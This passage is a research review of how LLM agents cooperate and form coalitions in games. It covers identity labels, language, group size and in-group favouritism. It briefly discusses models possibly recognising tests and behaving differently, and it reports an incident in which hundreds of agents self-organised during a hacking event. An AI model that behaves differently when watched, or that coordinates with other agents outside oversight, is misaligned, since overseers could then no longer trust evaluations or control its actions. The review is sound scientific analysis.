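Potter and colleagues used a regression that allows for each model appearing in many pairs, because the 276 pairs come from only 23 models and are far from independent. They didn't vary similarity experimentally, so something else about the models could explain the result. Similarity remained the strongest predictor after they controlled for identical models, shared families, shared tokenizers and size. But the remaining effect seems small, at about 0.06 standard deviations across the full range of similarity, if they standardized the outcomes as the paper describes.

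These games have only two players, so they can't show whether two similar agents would ally against a third. If similar agents do ally, an experiment with copies of one model would miss it, because every pair is equally similar. Such an experiment could overestimate how well a mixed group would cooperate, and it wouldn't show which agents would be left out. A better design would vary how many seats each model fills and rotate the models through the positions.

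### New wording

Cobben and colleagues found that adding numerical payoffs to their stories reduced the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points. In games where two players only had to pick the same option, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points, apparently because some models had been picking whatever came first. Agents that choose partners from a list may also favor the first name, which is another reason to shuffle the list.

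The language of play also matters. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues found that agents told to be cooperative contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points, though Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. The paper's prisoner's dilemma results are inconsistent: constant defection is associated with Arabic and Vietnamese in the main text, but in the appendix it is most common in English, and unconditional cooperation is most common in Vietnamese. It's reasonable to conclude that language can change how these 2024 models play, but not that a particular language makes them selfish.

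Describing a game differently can reverse an effect. Lorè and colleagues presented the same games as business, team or international problems, among others. Letting agents exchange messages made their moves steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing, but less steady in five, most of which used social or team framings.

### Telling agents who they are

Labels are a kind of wording that is directly relevant to coalitions. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, September 2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into two games. In one, three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In the other, the agents had to agree on whom to remove, one at a time, until only a few were left. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others.

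Some groups of agents saw no labels, some saw every agent's true model family, and some saw the family names shuffled so that each agent had a false identity. The table shows how closely the coalitions they formed matched the labels, or the true families when there were no labels, for nine agents in three equal families. A score near 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

| Game | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels |
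|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Removing agents | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With shuffled labels, the groups hardly matched the true families (0.10 and 0.13), so agents were responding to what they had been told rather than to any resemblance between related models. Arbitrary colours also divided the agents. With 12 agents, true labels lowered the success rate from 99% to 86% in the election and from 82.5% to 50% in the removal game.

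The removal game tests coordination, and its results aren't evidence of hostility towards outsiders. All the agents shared the goal of removal, because the whole group won if it shrank enough before the deadline and lost otherwise, and an agent lost nothing by being removed. "Remove the other colour first" may just have been a convenient way to agree on a target. The design may also have encouraged this rule, since the group had to shrink to the size of its smallest family, and removing everyone else would leave that family intact.

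Labels may also matter less when agents have to give something up to favour their group. In Chen (2026), *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, agents in two arbitrary groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Most models strongly favoured their own group from the label alone when they couldn't keep any points. When they could keep points for themselves, the median gap between what insiders and outsiders received fell from about 6 points to about 2 among the models with a clear label effect. What agents had seen their group do in earlier rounds then mattered more than the label. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents had nothing to lose by following labels, so their result might also shrink if they did.

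### New models

Chen ran the same experiment on 18 models, and the newest ones behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no favouritism. But GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members. A new model can therefore show the effect in one version of the experiment but not in another, so researchers should try more than one version before reporting that the effect has disappeared.

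A replication can also confirm a result's main point but overturn some of its details, as happened with the airport negotiation game. Replication becomes impossible if the original model is no longer available. When Cobben and colleagues reran their benchmark, two of its 15 models had already been withdrawn, which is a good reason to include open-weight models.

### Larger groups

Three players can form seven coalitions, counting single players, while ten can form 1,023, so agents that bargain well in groups of three may not be able to keep track of the possible coalitions in larger groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency at a shared task from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

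Group size can also have a non-linear effect, rather than causing a gradual decline. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found such an effect, which differed between models, so results from groups of 4 and 8 may not hold for groups of 50. More agreement in a larger group isn't necessarily good. In an investment task in *CollabSim* (2026), agents became more aligned as groups grew, apparently because they all learned to invest privately and avoid being exploited.

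Population size can also change which agents spread. Huynh, Pham and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy whoever earns more. In a single group of six, everyone shares the same pool and the same risk, so the player who pays least always earns most, and models that paid little took over. With 30 agents mixing at random, groups with too many low-paying members lost their savings more often, and a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

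### Real consequences

Points in a prompt have no value outside the game. Chen's results show that even an imaginary loss can change a model's behaviour, so a real one might change it further, in a direction that is hard to predict.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and it found them in 0.34% of cases on average, with no model above 2%. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, just as forecasting models used later knowledge that their reasoning never mentioned. A more informative test would present the same decision once as a textbook game and once as part of ordinary work. The benchmark comes close to this, and models cooperated in about 47% of the prisoner's dilemma stories but defected about 91% of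 the time when they saw only the payoffs. But the stories also gave them reasons to cooperate, so recognition isn't the only possible explanation for the difference.

Evidence from deployed agents would avoid some of these problems, but there is little of it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* cites an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR into a hacking incident. About 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents had organized themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed. This shows that agents can organize on a large scale outside a game, but not that they chose some partners over others, shared gains or shut anyone out. It is also only one incident, and investigators tend to study incidents in which something went wrong.

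Companies that run teams of agents built on different models could use ordinary work to test whether the laboratory result carries over. They could show agents each other's model names on a random half of jobs and hide them on the rest, then record who asks whom for help, who refuses and who gets access to shared computing power. If agents favoured their own model family only when they could see the names, the result would have carried over to a setting with real consequences. Each job would count as one observation, however many messages the agents exchanged.
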